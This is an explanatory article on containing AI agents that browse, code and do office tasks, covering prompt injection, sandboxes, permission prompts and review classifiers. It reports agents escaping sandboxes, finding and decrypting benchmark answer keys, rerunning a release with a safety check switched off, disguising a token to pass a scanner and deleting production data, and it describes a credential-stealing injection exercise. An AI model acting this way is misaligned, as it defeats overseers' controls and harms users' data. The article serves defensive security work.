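# Containing AI agents that browse the web, run code and carry out tasks on a user's computer

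## What does it mean to contain an AI agent on someone's computer?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again until it finishes the task. Agents now click through websites in people's own browsers, run commands on programmers' laptops and turn folders of office files into reports, often with nobody watching each step. Containment means limiting what an agent can reach or change, and enforcing those limits in ordinary software outside the model. The limits should restrict the damage if the agent makes a mistake or somebody tricks it. Computer scientists were writing about how to confine untrustworthy programs in the early 1970s, and their ideas still apply to AI agents.

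### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or visit a web page on its own. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, sends it text, reads its output and carries out the actions the output specifies. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces this loop with an example in which a user asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet.

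The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools (here a weather service and a spreadsheet writer), stored notes such as the user's location, and the request itself. The model returns structured text that proposes using the weather tool for this city and these seven days. The harness parses the proposal, contacts the weather service, adds the forecast to the end of the text so far, and sends it all back to the model. The model then proposes writing seven rows to a file. The harness writes the file and adds a note that the write worked. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a preset maximum number of steps, and the user gets a message that the spreadsheet is ready.

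The model only proposes actions, so the harness (the software that carries them out) can refuse an action or run it somewhere it can do little harm. But inspecting proposals isn't enough when an agent can run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), as many can. The harness can inspect the command itself but not everything the command sets off. For example, a one-line command to install a software package may download and run thousands of lines of code that neither the model nor the harness has examined. An effective limit therefore has to apply to the programs an agent starts as well as to the agent itself.

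### Browser agents, coding agents and task agents

A browser agent reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates in a browser. Google's auto browse feature in Chrome can fill shopping carts and make reservations, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT takes on Google Gemini in Chrome with new AI features*. It began in Google's most expensive AI subscriptions, and McNeal (2026) reported in December, in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, that Google was extending it to a cheaper plan in the US and India. OpenAI's rival Chrome extension can, with the appropriate permissions, act on sites where the user is already signed in, such as Gmail or Salesforce, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*.

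A coding agent reads and edits a software project and runs commands in a shell. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, runs on the developer's own machine and has access to its files, shell and network. Much of what outsiders know about its containment comes from Anthropic's May 2026 engineering post, *How we contain Claude across products*. Anthropic is describing its own products there, though it also reports several of its failures. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, complained that makers of sandboxing products rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them, but praised the post as an exception.

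A task agent carries out office work in many steps across files, applications and online services. Exame's *Claude Cowork* (2026) gives the example of a marketing employee who hands over a spreadsheet of performance figures and asks for the trends and a finished report. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* announced that the company was merging Cowork into its main chat product. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026) reports that, for business customers, a task that needs to run code or work with files now moves to an isolated environment on servers that Anthropic manages. The May post describes the desktop version of Cowork, which works in a folder on the user's own computer.

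These types of agent overlap. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* describes a task agent with its own browser, separate from the user's tabs and logins, while OpenAI's task agent can control tabs the user already has open. Whether an agent uses a separate browser or the user's own tabs matters more for safety than the product's label.

### What the user's permissions allow

An operating system limits what a program may do mainly according to the account it runs under. If a developer starts a coding agent from a terminal with no further restrictions in place, the agent runs under the developer's account. The operating system then cannot distinguish a delete command that the developer typed from one that the model proposed. The agent can read private keys, erase family photographs and send documents to any address on the internet, because the developer can. Similarly, a website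 recognises a returning customer by a cookie, a small file that the browser sends with each request, and the browser sends the same cookie when an agent clicks.

Security engineers use the term blast radius for the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the size of the damage. It reports in a post that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the blast radius keeps growing because people give capable agents more access. The company says that a year before the post it would have rejected outright giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine there. In April 2026, it held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the blast radius too high.

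### Prompt injection

Suppose an agent requests a forecast from a weather service, and the response includes a sentence telling the agent to email the user's tax return to a stranger. This is a prompt injection attack, in which someone plants instructions in content that the agent reads. The attack succeeds if the agent follows those instructions as if the user had given them. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's computer, because they can plant the instructions in a web page, a shared document or a comment in a code project.

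Models are prone to following instructions planted in the content they read because the standing instructions, the user's request and outside content, such as a weather service's reply, all reach them as one sequence of text. The model computes its next output from the whole sequence. Developers label the parts and train models to give the user's words more weight than a web page's, but the labels are just more input, and training makes some responses less likely without ruling any out. Better labels would not fully solve the problem, because agents often have to follow instructions they find in content. A coding agent setting up a new project, for example, has to read the installation notes and do what they say. To tell such notes from an attack, the model has to judge what the user would want, and it can judge wrongly.

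Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents and found that all of them fed trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. They also point out that safety rules written into an agent's instruction files depend on the model to follow them, so text that arrives later can override them. They advise treating the model as completely untrusted, just as the designer of an operating system assumes that some user will eventually open a malicious attachment. They think it infeasible to make models resistant to such manipulation in the foreseeable future. This judgement rests on the large number of published attacks, not on a proof, but a designer does little harm by accepting it even if it is too pessimistic.

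### Training, supervision and limits on reach

There are three broad ways to reduce the harm. Developers can train the model to behave well and resist manipulation. The user can supervise the agent's actions through approval prompts, which stop the agent until the user answers, or a separate review model can permit or refuse each proposed action. The people who build and run the agent can also limit what it can reach.

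Training and supervision both make harm less likely, but neither rules it out. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of prompt injection attacks from the company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against its model Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in around 5–6% of cases after 100 attempts in which they could adapt. Repetition alone could explain the rise, since 100 independent attempts at 0.1% each would give nearly a 10% chance of at least one success. These are excellent results, but the remaining risk is still a concern for anyone whose agent reads hostile pages every day. Supervision can also fail, because people stop paying attention and review models misjudge.

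A limit on reach can keep the tax return out of the environment where the agent's programs run, so that no wording of the planted sentence will extract it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, states that an attacker who has fully manipulated a model gains nothing if the system refuses the action regardless of intent. It adds that a perfectly well-meaning model can still do something dangerous on a system that refuses nothing.

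"Fixed" here means that the limit does not depend on what the model outputs. It can still fail, because the software that enforces it can have bugs and the person who sets it can draw it in the wrong place. A limit also doesn't prevent harm inside the permitted area. An agent that is allowed to change one folder can ruin everything in that folder. Limits also make an agent less useful. When Claude runs code for a user of the claude.ai website, it does so in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers, where it can do very little damage but also cannot touch the files on the user's machine. In return, a tight limit allows the agent to work with less supervision. Anthropic supplies a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended, without asking before each action.

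### Where the risk comes from and where defences can go

Anthropic sorts the risks by source: user misuse, model misbehaviour and outside attacks. User misuse can be malicious or merely careless, as when someone tells the agent to get around an annoying check or run a destructive command they do not understand. Model misbehaviour is harm that nobody asked for. The company says it has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and work out which benchmark they were taking and decrypt its answer key. It also says that more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. Outside attacks include prompt injection and conventional hacking of the software around the model.

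In practice, the categories overlap. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a ready-to-paste prompt that read like routine work. The setup steps included instructions for Claude Code to read the file holding the employee's cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. When it was retried 25 times, Claude completed the theft 24 times. The attack came from someone else, but the user supplied the instruction, so defences that check for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that the only measures that would have helped were blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach, neither of which depends on identifying who was at fault.

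Both of those are defences in the environment, which is one of three places where Anthropic puts defences. The environment includes the machine or sandbox the agent runs in, the folders it can see and the rules on outgoing traffic (egress control). The second place is the model, where defences include training, standing instructions and classifiers that watch for suspicious input or behaviour. The third is the outside content an agent can reach through web search, plugins and connectors, which are links to outside services or local tools. Checking a connector for malware does not make the data it delivers safe, since a connector with no malware to the code-hosting site GitHub can still load a poisoned text file into the model's context. Narrow permissions also help. An agent that can read a database but not write to it is suitable for many more uses than one that can do both.

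### Older ideas: confinement, least privilege and the confused deputy

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote. Even if the program can access only the data it needs, it may pass that data on to its owner. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak generally leaves the customer with no evidence. The program could keep the data in its memory until its owner calls it and collects the data, encode the data in the bill for its services, or vary its use of the machine so that another program can read a message in the slowdowns. Total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program, would stop all these leaks, but Lampson found it "quite impractical". He proposed instead that a confined program may call another only if the customer trusts that other program or confines it too. The same rule applies to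 agents. If a sandboxed agent can call a connector that runs outside the sandbox, the user has to trust the connector too. Any web address that an agent must contact to do its job can also carry data out, like the bill in Lampson's example.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* collected principles for controlling access to stored data, two of which recur throughout the work on agents. Least privilege means that every program runs with the smallest set of permissions its job requires, which limits the damage from an accident. Pirch and colleagues apply this principle to agents' tools, so that a weather tool gets no access to private email and a spreadsheet tool gets no unrestricted shell. The principle is harder to apply to the agent as a whole, because its job is whatever the user asks next and nobody can list the necessary permissions in advance.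 Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, so a single unchecked route defeats it. IronClaw, one of the agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, runs the tools it calls directly in a restricted environment, with access only to a workspace folder and a list of approved web addresses. But tools that it reaches through a server for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connectors, run outside that environment.

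Hardy described the confused deputy problem in 1988, in *The Confused Deputy*, using the example of a compiler (a program that translates source code into runnable form) at a company that sold computing time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and also the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler was allowed to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own permissions and the user who ran it, and had no way to keep them apart. He did not blame any line of its code. He favoured capabilities, which are references that both name a file and grant the right to use it. With capabilities, a user who wants output written to a file has to give the compiler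 the right to write there.

A browser agent on a hostile page is in much the same position as the compiler. It can follow the page author's instructions using the authority of the user's login. Programmers can rewrite a compiler so that it specifies which authority it is using for each file. A language model cannot do this reliably because it receives the user's words and the page author's words in a single text, so the harness and the operating system have to keep the two apart.

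### Process sandbox, container and virtual machine

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can use only the files, network connections and functions it has been granted. Engineers build sandboxes in several ways, which are easiest to compare by what the agent's programs still share with the host, the real machine. An important part they may share is the kernel, the core of an operating system, which handles every program's requests for files, memory and network connections.

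In a process sandbox, the agent's programs run directly on the host, and the host's kernel refuses some of their requests. The programs share the host's kernel and usually its files, except those that the sandbox's rules put off limits. This kind of sandbox starts quickly and is convenient for developers because their tools are already there. Its weakness is that it depends on the rules being right. If someone forgets to restrict a folder, the agent's programs can access the real files in it.

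A container gives the programs their own files, list of running processes and view of the network. The programs can't access the host's other files unless someone has deliberately connected them. The container normally shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel, or in the software that sets up the container, can let a program escape. Rashidi cites a 2024 flaw, now patched, in runc, a program that starts containers. It left open a reference to a directory on the host, which a specially crafted container could use to reach the host's files. Some containers reduce this risk by putting another layer between the programs and the host's kernel, and Anthropic uses one of this kind for code on claude.ai.

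A virtual machine, or VM, is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the simulation, to reach the host. The VM and the host share the physical hardware, the hypervisor and any folders the user connects. A VM has to start a whole operating system before any work begins, and its isolation also hides its activity from outside monitoring. Companies that evaluated Cowork asked Anthropic why their security software, which monitors employees' computers for intrusions, could not see into the VM.

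Process sandboxes are usually the easiest to break out of, followed by containers and then VMs. Actual safety depends less on this order than it might seem. Anthropic reports that the standard components in its products, the hypervisors and system filters, held up, and that the flaws appeared in the software it had built around them. Every one of these barriers also has deliberate openings, because an agent with no files and no network is of little use. A process sandbox that holds one project folder and has no network may protect a good deal, while a VM with the user's whole home folder connected and unrestricted internet access protects almost nothing the user cares about. None of the three protects much by itself when an agent works in the user's own logged-in browser, because the user's mail and bank account are on other companies' servers and the login that opens them is on the agent's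 side of the barrier.

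## How do the risks differ between browser, coding and task agents?

The risks differ mainly because people give the three types of agent different access. The table assumes a common setup for each: a browser agent in the user's own browser, a coding agent on a developer's laptop with no sandbox, and a desktop task agent that runs its code in a VM, as Cowork does.

| | Browser agent | Coding agent | Task agent |
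|---|---|---|---|
| What can it read? | Any page the user could open, including private pages behind a login | The project and every other file the developer's account can open | The chosen folder, plus whatever connectors deliver |
| What can it change? | Whatever the user could change by clicking, such as orders, messages and account settings | Code, other files, and remote systems that accept the developer's credentials | The files in the folder, plus whatever connectors permit |
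| Which credentials are within reach? | Existing logins, which work whenever the agent clicks | Private keys and access tokens stored in files | None in the VM, though each connector brings its own access |
| Who can plant hostile text? | Site owners, advertisers, anyone who can post a review | Anyone who contributes to a project the developer opens, or to a connector's data | Anyone who can send the user a file or edit a shared one |
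| Which harms are hardest to undo? | Payments, sent messages, leaked private data | Leaked secrets, deleted live databases | Leaked documents, deleted files that have no second copy |
| Can the typical user judge its actions? | Usually, if the action is a familiar one such as a purchase | Often, if the command is short | Often not, if the work involves shell commands |

### Credentials and access

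The model behind Google Chrome's agent has no direct access to saved passwords, and Chrome asks the user before signing in to a site with one (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). These protections help only on sites where the user is signed out, because the agent doesn't need a password where the user is already signed in.

Coding agents can often read secrets directly. Developers' machines often hold many of them, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which draws on the experience of the company's AI red team (staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses). Some are access tokens for outside services, kept in settings files in the project folder. Others are private keys that open other computers, kept in a standard folder. An attacker who obtains a token can use it from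 their own computer long after the agent has stopped. A browser login is harder to steal this way, because an agent that only clicks and types can use the login without seeing the cookie behind it.

Cowork's VM removes most of this exposure. The user's credentials stay in the host's password store (the keychain), and the VM can access only the chosen folder and a settings folder. But Anthropic says this boundary holds only until the user adds connectors. If the user connects a mailbox, the task agent gains much of the access that makes a browser agent risky, even though it has no browser.

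### Planting instructions and spotting them

The web gives attackers the widest reach. Parker lists malicious sites, content from other companies embedded in a page, and user-written text such as reviews as possible sources of attack. An attacker doesn't have to own a website or lure anyone to it, and can instead post a review on an honest shop's page. Google's automated tests prioritize social media posts and advertisements, which can show the same hostile text to many people at once.

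To reach a coding agent, an attacker has to get text into a project that a developer will open. NVIDIA lists routes including malicious repositories (stores of project files and their history), changes that outsiders propose to a project, and the instruction files that coding agents read. Developers routinely open strangers' projects, so this isn't much of an obstacle. Fewer people can reach a typical task agent, because they have to send the user a file or be able to edit files in a shared folder. But office workers have little reason to suspect a document from a colleague or a regular supplier.

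Users also differ in how well they can check the agent's work. Anthropic designed Claude Code assuming that its average user can read shell commands and knows which ones delete files, but it did not assume this of Cowork's users. Anthropic gives the example of a one-line command that finds and deletes every temporary file in a folder, which a programmer can read at a glance but most office workers cannot.

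Browser actions are easier to understand, because nearly everyone who uses a browser agent has bought something online. Chrome shows each step in a log, and its agent is supposed to pause before a purchase or a message. A user can tell whether they want to spend $40 on headphones, but they are much less likely to notice that a long web address contains a line copied from their email.

### What can be undone

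Coding agents' mistakes are easier to repair. Developers normally use version control, software that records earlier states of a project, so they can inspect and reverse an agent's edits. For this reason, Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with a review model, lets the agent edit project files without a review. Many office folders have no such history unless a cloud storage service keeps old versions. Version control can't restore everything a coding agent can change, such as a customer database on a remote server.

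Nobody can reverse a leak, although a developer who notices a stolen token in time can limit the damage by cancelling it and issuing a new one. No such remedy exists once a stranger has read a medical letter. Payments and messages can sometimes be remedied, since a bank may return the money and a recipient may agree to ignore an email. Containment therefore has to stop leaks before they happen, whereas backups or a delay before deletion can allow recovery if an agent deletes something it shouldn't.

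### One hostile instruction in three places

Suppose an attacker hides the same instruction in a customer review on a shop's web page, a code project's README (its introductory notes) and a document in a shared folder. The instruction is to find whatever looks most confidential and send it to the attacker. Suppose also that the model always follows the instruction, so the outcome depends only on the agent's access and the limits around it.

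A user asks a browser agent to compare headphones, and the agent reads a review on a web page. Because the user is signed in to a mail service in the same browser, the agent can also open and read their mailbox. It could then leak what it finds by emailing it, typing it into a form on another site, or opening a web address that contains the private text. Parker warns about this last kind of leak.

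A container or VM around the browser would not prevent this, since the login would be inside it. Limiting which sites the agent may use for each task could prevent it, since a search for headphones doesn't require a mailbox. This limit is weaker if the user asks the agent to find last year's order in their email and buy the same model again, because the browser then has to permit both the mail service and the shop. The agent could post private text as a review on the shop's site, where the attacker can read it. The user would then depend on the agent pausing for confirmation or on another check recognising the post as suspicious.

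When a developer asks a coding agent to install a project and run its tests, the agent has to read the README. It can also read the access tokens in the project folder and, without a sandbox, the developer's private keys and personal documents. It can send all of these to any address on the internet with a single shell command.

A rule against reading outside the project folder would protect the keys and the documents but not the tokens. Blocking connections to unapproved addresses would stop the agent from sending any of them directly to the attacker's server, and NVIDIA's red team considers this control mandatory. It also considers two restrictions on writing mandatory, because an agent that cannot send data now may be able to set up a later transfer. The first is for the operating system to block writes outside the project folder, because some files there run automatically whenever the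 developer opens a new terminal. The second is to prevent the agent from changing agents' configuration files, wherever they are, because these can contain commands that often run outside the sandbox.

Suppose an employee asks a task agent to summarise a folder of supplier contracts, and one supplier has planted a malicious instruction in its contract. In a VM like Cowork's, the agent can read everything in the folder, including rival suppliers' contracts and any stray files such as a salary list, but it cannot read the rest of the laptop. Programs in the VM can contact only approved addresses, which blocks the simplest way to send files out. However, an outsider showed Anthropic that files could leave Cowork through an approved address.

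Data can also leave through connectors. If the employee has connected a mail account, the agent can attach the salary list to a message. A list of approved network addresses doesn't prevent this, because the employee has approved the mail service. The best protection is to give the agent a folder that contains only the contracts, and to use a mail connector that can read messages but not send them.

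An attacker could equally tell the agent to delete files on the laptop, and rules on outgoing traffic would not prevent this. Agents also delete things when no attacker is involved.

### Damage that nobody asked for

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour and gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but does more than the user would approve of. An agent can also misjudge what its action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. In the log, the trouble comes from agents that are trying to help in these ways. The other two reasons are prompt injection and a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic said it does not currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice.

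Anthropic gives several examples, some of which it adapted from the log:

- A user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.
- A user said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared group of computers, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to someone else.
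- An agent ran into a login error and began searching through settings files for other access tokens instead of asking the user.
- An agent wanted to share a script to get help with a fault, and composed a command to post it on a public text-sharing service.
- A safety check stopped an agent from releasing a new version of some software, so the agent tried again with the check switched off.
- An agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster.

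Overeager actions are hard to detect because they look like ordinary problem-solving. The list comes from one company's staff, and Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks went well, so we can't use it to estimate how often such actions happen, but it does suggest which limits are useful. Most of these actions affected shared systems or outside services, so confining the agent to a project folder would have done little to prevent them unless the sandbox also blocked the connection. Narrower permissions would have helped more. The code server could let the agent create branches but not delete them, and the computing cluster could let people cancel only their own jobs. The release system could enforce the safety check itself, so that no command option could turn it off.

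The best-documented public case of an agent deleting a user's data happened at PocketOS, a small software company serving car-rental businesses. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports the account of its founder, Jer Crane. He said that on April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which its customers depended on, and the backups in nine seconds, with a single request to the hosting company Railway. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* identifies the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and reports that it was working on the staging environment, a copy of a service for trying out changes.

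Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a Railway access token on the user's machine. Nobody had told it to delete a database, but it decided that doing so was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project or environment. The agent sent its request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service, and the API deleted the data immediately. A person deleting the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

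Both Crane and Railway had reputations to protect, but their accounts agree that one request caused the deletion. Crane said the agent had deleted the backups, but Abdelwahab says they only looked unavailable. Railway recovered all the data. More than any one agent or API, Crane blamed the industry for connecting agents to live systems too quickly. Abdelwahab accepts that Railway was partly to blame, because its token page made the most powerful tokens the easiest to create.

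At least three limits could have prevented the loss or made it easy to reverse. A token restricted to the staging environment could not have deleted the production database. A sandbox that hid the token would have left the agent unable to authorise its request. The third limit is a 48-hour delay on deletions through the API, which Railway has since introduced. It protects customers who get the other two wrong. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's connector, which leaves no token on the user's disk and covers only the projects the user selects. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing, so he goes too far in claiming that the connector's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

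Agents doing office work can cause similar accidents with a simpler technical setup. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted the current syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude of the University of Chicago. According to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*, he had asked the agent to update the page numbers in an older set of notes and gone to lunch. The agent told him what it had deleted and asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox, his cloud storage service. He was able to restore them because Dropbox had kept earlier versions.

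Neither article says which Claude product Baude used or what access he had given it. In any case, a folder boundary doesn't stop an agent from deleting files in a folder it needs for the task. Cowork has a setting that lets the agent change files but not delete them, which would suit a job like renumbering pages. The agent could still overwrite a good file with a bad one, so the user would also need to keep old versions.

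The agent must not be able to reach those old versions. TechRadar's *I broke something* describes a developer who told Claude Code to work only on copies. The test folder contained 614 pointers that looked like ordinary folders but led to the developer's live files. When the agent cleaned up the test folder, it reportedly followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, along with the project's local version history. The story is based on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted, so the details are uncertain. The failure is plausible, though, and a second copy on another service would have survived it.

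### Do more capable models need fewer limits?

Containment may remain important as models improve because, in Anthropic's view, more capable models make fewer mistakes but also find more routes that nobody thought to forbid. The best evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), which describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods.

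OpenAI tested the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions, which are to submit results publicly on GitHub. A sandbox was supposed to block outside access, so the model looked for a weakness in it, found one after an hour and published its result. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record entries cite it.

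The model followed the benchmark's instructions, which came with the project, over what the user had said. This resembles a prompt injection, although nobody had planted the instructions to deceive the model.

In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login token, so the model disguised the token. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

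OpenAI reports that earlier models gave up on the GitHub submission when the sandbox stopped them. This supports Anthropic's view, and it is close to a direct comparison because the task and the obstacle were the same. But it is one company's account of a few incidents, with no figures for how often they occurred. The comparison also can't separate skill from persistence, since OpenAI had trained the new model to keep trying. A persistent model of moderate skill might find a hole that a more skilled model would miss because it stopped at the first error.

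The episode was worse than Anthropic's description would suggest, because OpenAI had written its restriction down and backed it with a sandbox. Forgetting may also have contributed. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember helped. Such lapses may well become rarer as models improve.

The evidence that more capable models make fewer mistakes is weaker. Anthropic says its newer models do better on most of its tests of behaviour, but its containment post gives no error rates for successive models. Even a large improvement might not reduce the total damage, because people also give better models longer tasks. If a new model makes half as many mistakes per action but takes ten times as many actions, it will make five times as many mistakes. The PocketOS deletion was a plain misjudgement by a capable model, and it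 did so much damage because the token gave access to the whole account.

OpenAI paused access to its long-running model, trained it further and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of these was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. It did no damage partly by luck, because it timed out before it ran.

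Developers should therefore test a sandbox again when they change models, rather than rely on its past record, particularly if the new model is more persistent. The weakness in OpenAI's sandbox may have been there all along, and the earlier models did not reveal it because they stopped trying.

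## Why is asking the user's permission not enough?

One way to prevent accidents like these is for the agent to ask the user before acting. Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but required the user to approve every file change, shell command and network connection. But within weeks, Anthropic saw approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they answer more of them.

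### How often users say yes

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless, so even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them, and these figures don't prove carelessness. A more telling figure is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work. Plans are written in ordinary language and appear far less often than permission prompts, and people evidently read them, although rejecting a plan may just mean asking for a better one.

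Many users bypass some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. A narrow rule, such as one that permits a code formatter, does little harm. But many people write rules that allow an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python. Such a rule permits almost anything, since a Python script can delete or upload a folder. Anthropic reports that 43% have interpreter rules and another 5% allow every shell command, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

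OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff, who use the company's coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off.

People have already lost files by running agents without checks. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Sottiaux said this happened most often when people ran Codex with full access and without a sandbox or review model. The model tried to change the setting for the user's home folder to point to a temporary folder, but made a mistake and deleted the real home folder.

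### Do people notice a dangerous command?

To test whether people notice dangerous permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

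Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused to approve the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, its review model for Claude Code, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The model blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the model allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), less than one percentage point more than the model alone.

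Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is good evidence of fatigue. But testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation, and showing them fewer prompts would not have made them good reviewers.

One limit of the study is that Anthropic sells the alternative that performed better. The testers also risked nothing of their own, and a developer with a live customer database might check commands more carefully, although knowing that they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful. The planted commands may also have been easy for the model to catch. They had been swapped in, so they probably had little to do with the task, and that should be easy to detect by comparing each action with the user's request. Anthropic doesn't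 report how many harmless commands the testers or the model refused, though a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. The result is therefore stronger evidence against permission prompts than for the model. Willison (2026) agrees that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the planted commands through.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with those that used auto mode. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the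 manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so these percentages don't describe ordinary work. Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval when the stakes are highest. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode whenever he works on live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if both modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report adjusting for the type of work or give the number of sessions.

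### How auto mode reviews an action

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists it as the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Suppose a user in this mode asks the agent to fix a failing test. The agent looks up the error on a web page, edits a file and runs a command.

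1. Before the text of the web page reaches the agent, a detector on Anthropic's servers scans it for signs of prompt injection. If it finds any, it adds a warning that tells the agent to treat the text with suspicion and keep to what the user asked for. The suspicious text still reaches the agent.

2. The harness sorts each action that the agent proposes into one of three tiers. Tools that only read or search go ahead, as do actions that match the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode suspends the broad rules, such as those for Python. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead. Everything else goes to the review model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, connectors and files outside the project.

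3. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, under an instruction to block if in doubt. If it finds no problem, the action runs. If it flags the action, it considers the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user. When a script has started the agent and nobody is there to ask, the run ends.

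The second look in step 3 reduces false alarms. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. But the second look also clears some dangerous actions. On 52 real overeager actions, the quick check missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%.

The classifier tries to judge whether the user authorised the specific action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. In its documentation for auto mode, Anthropic gives the example that "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project, but "force-push this branch" does. Some actions stay blocked even when the user explicitly asks for them. For instance, to send secrets to an outside address, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

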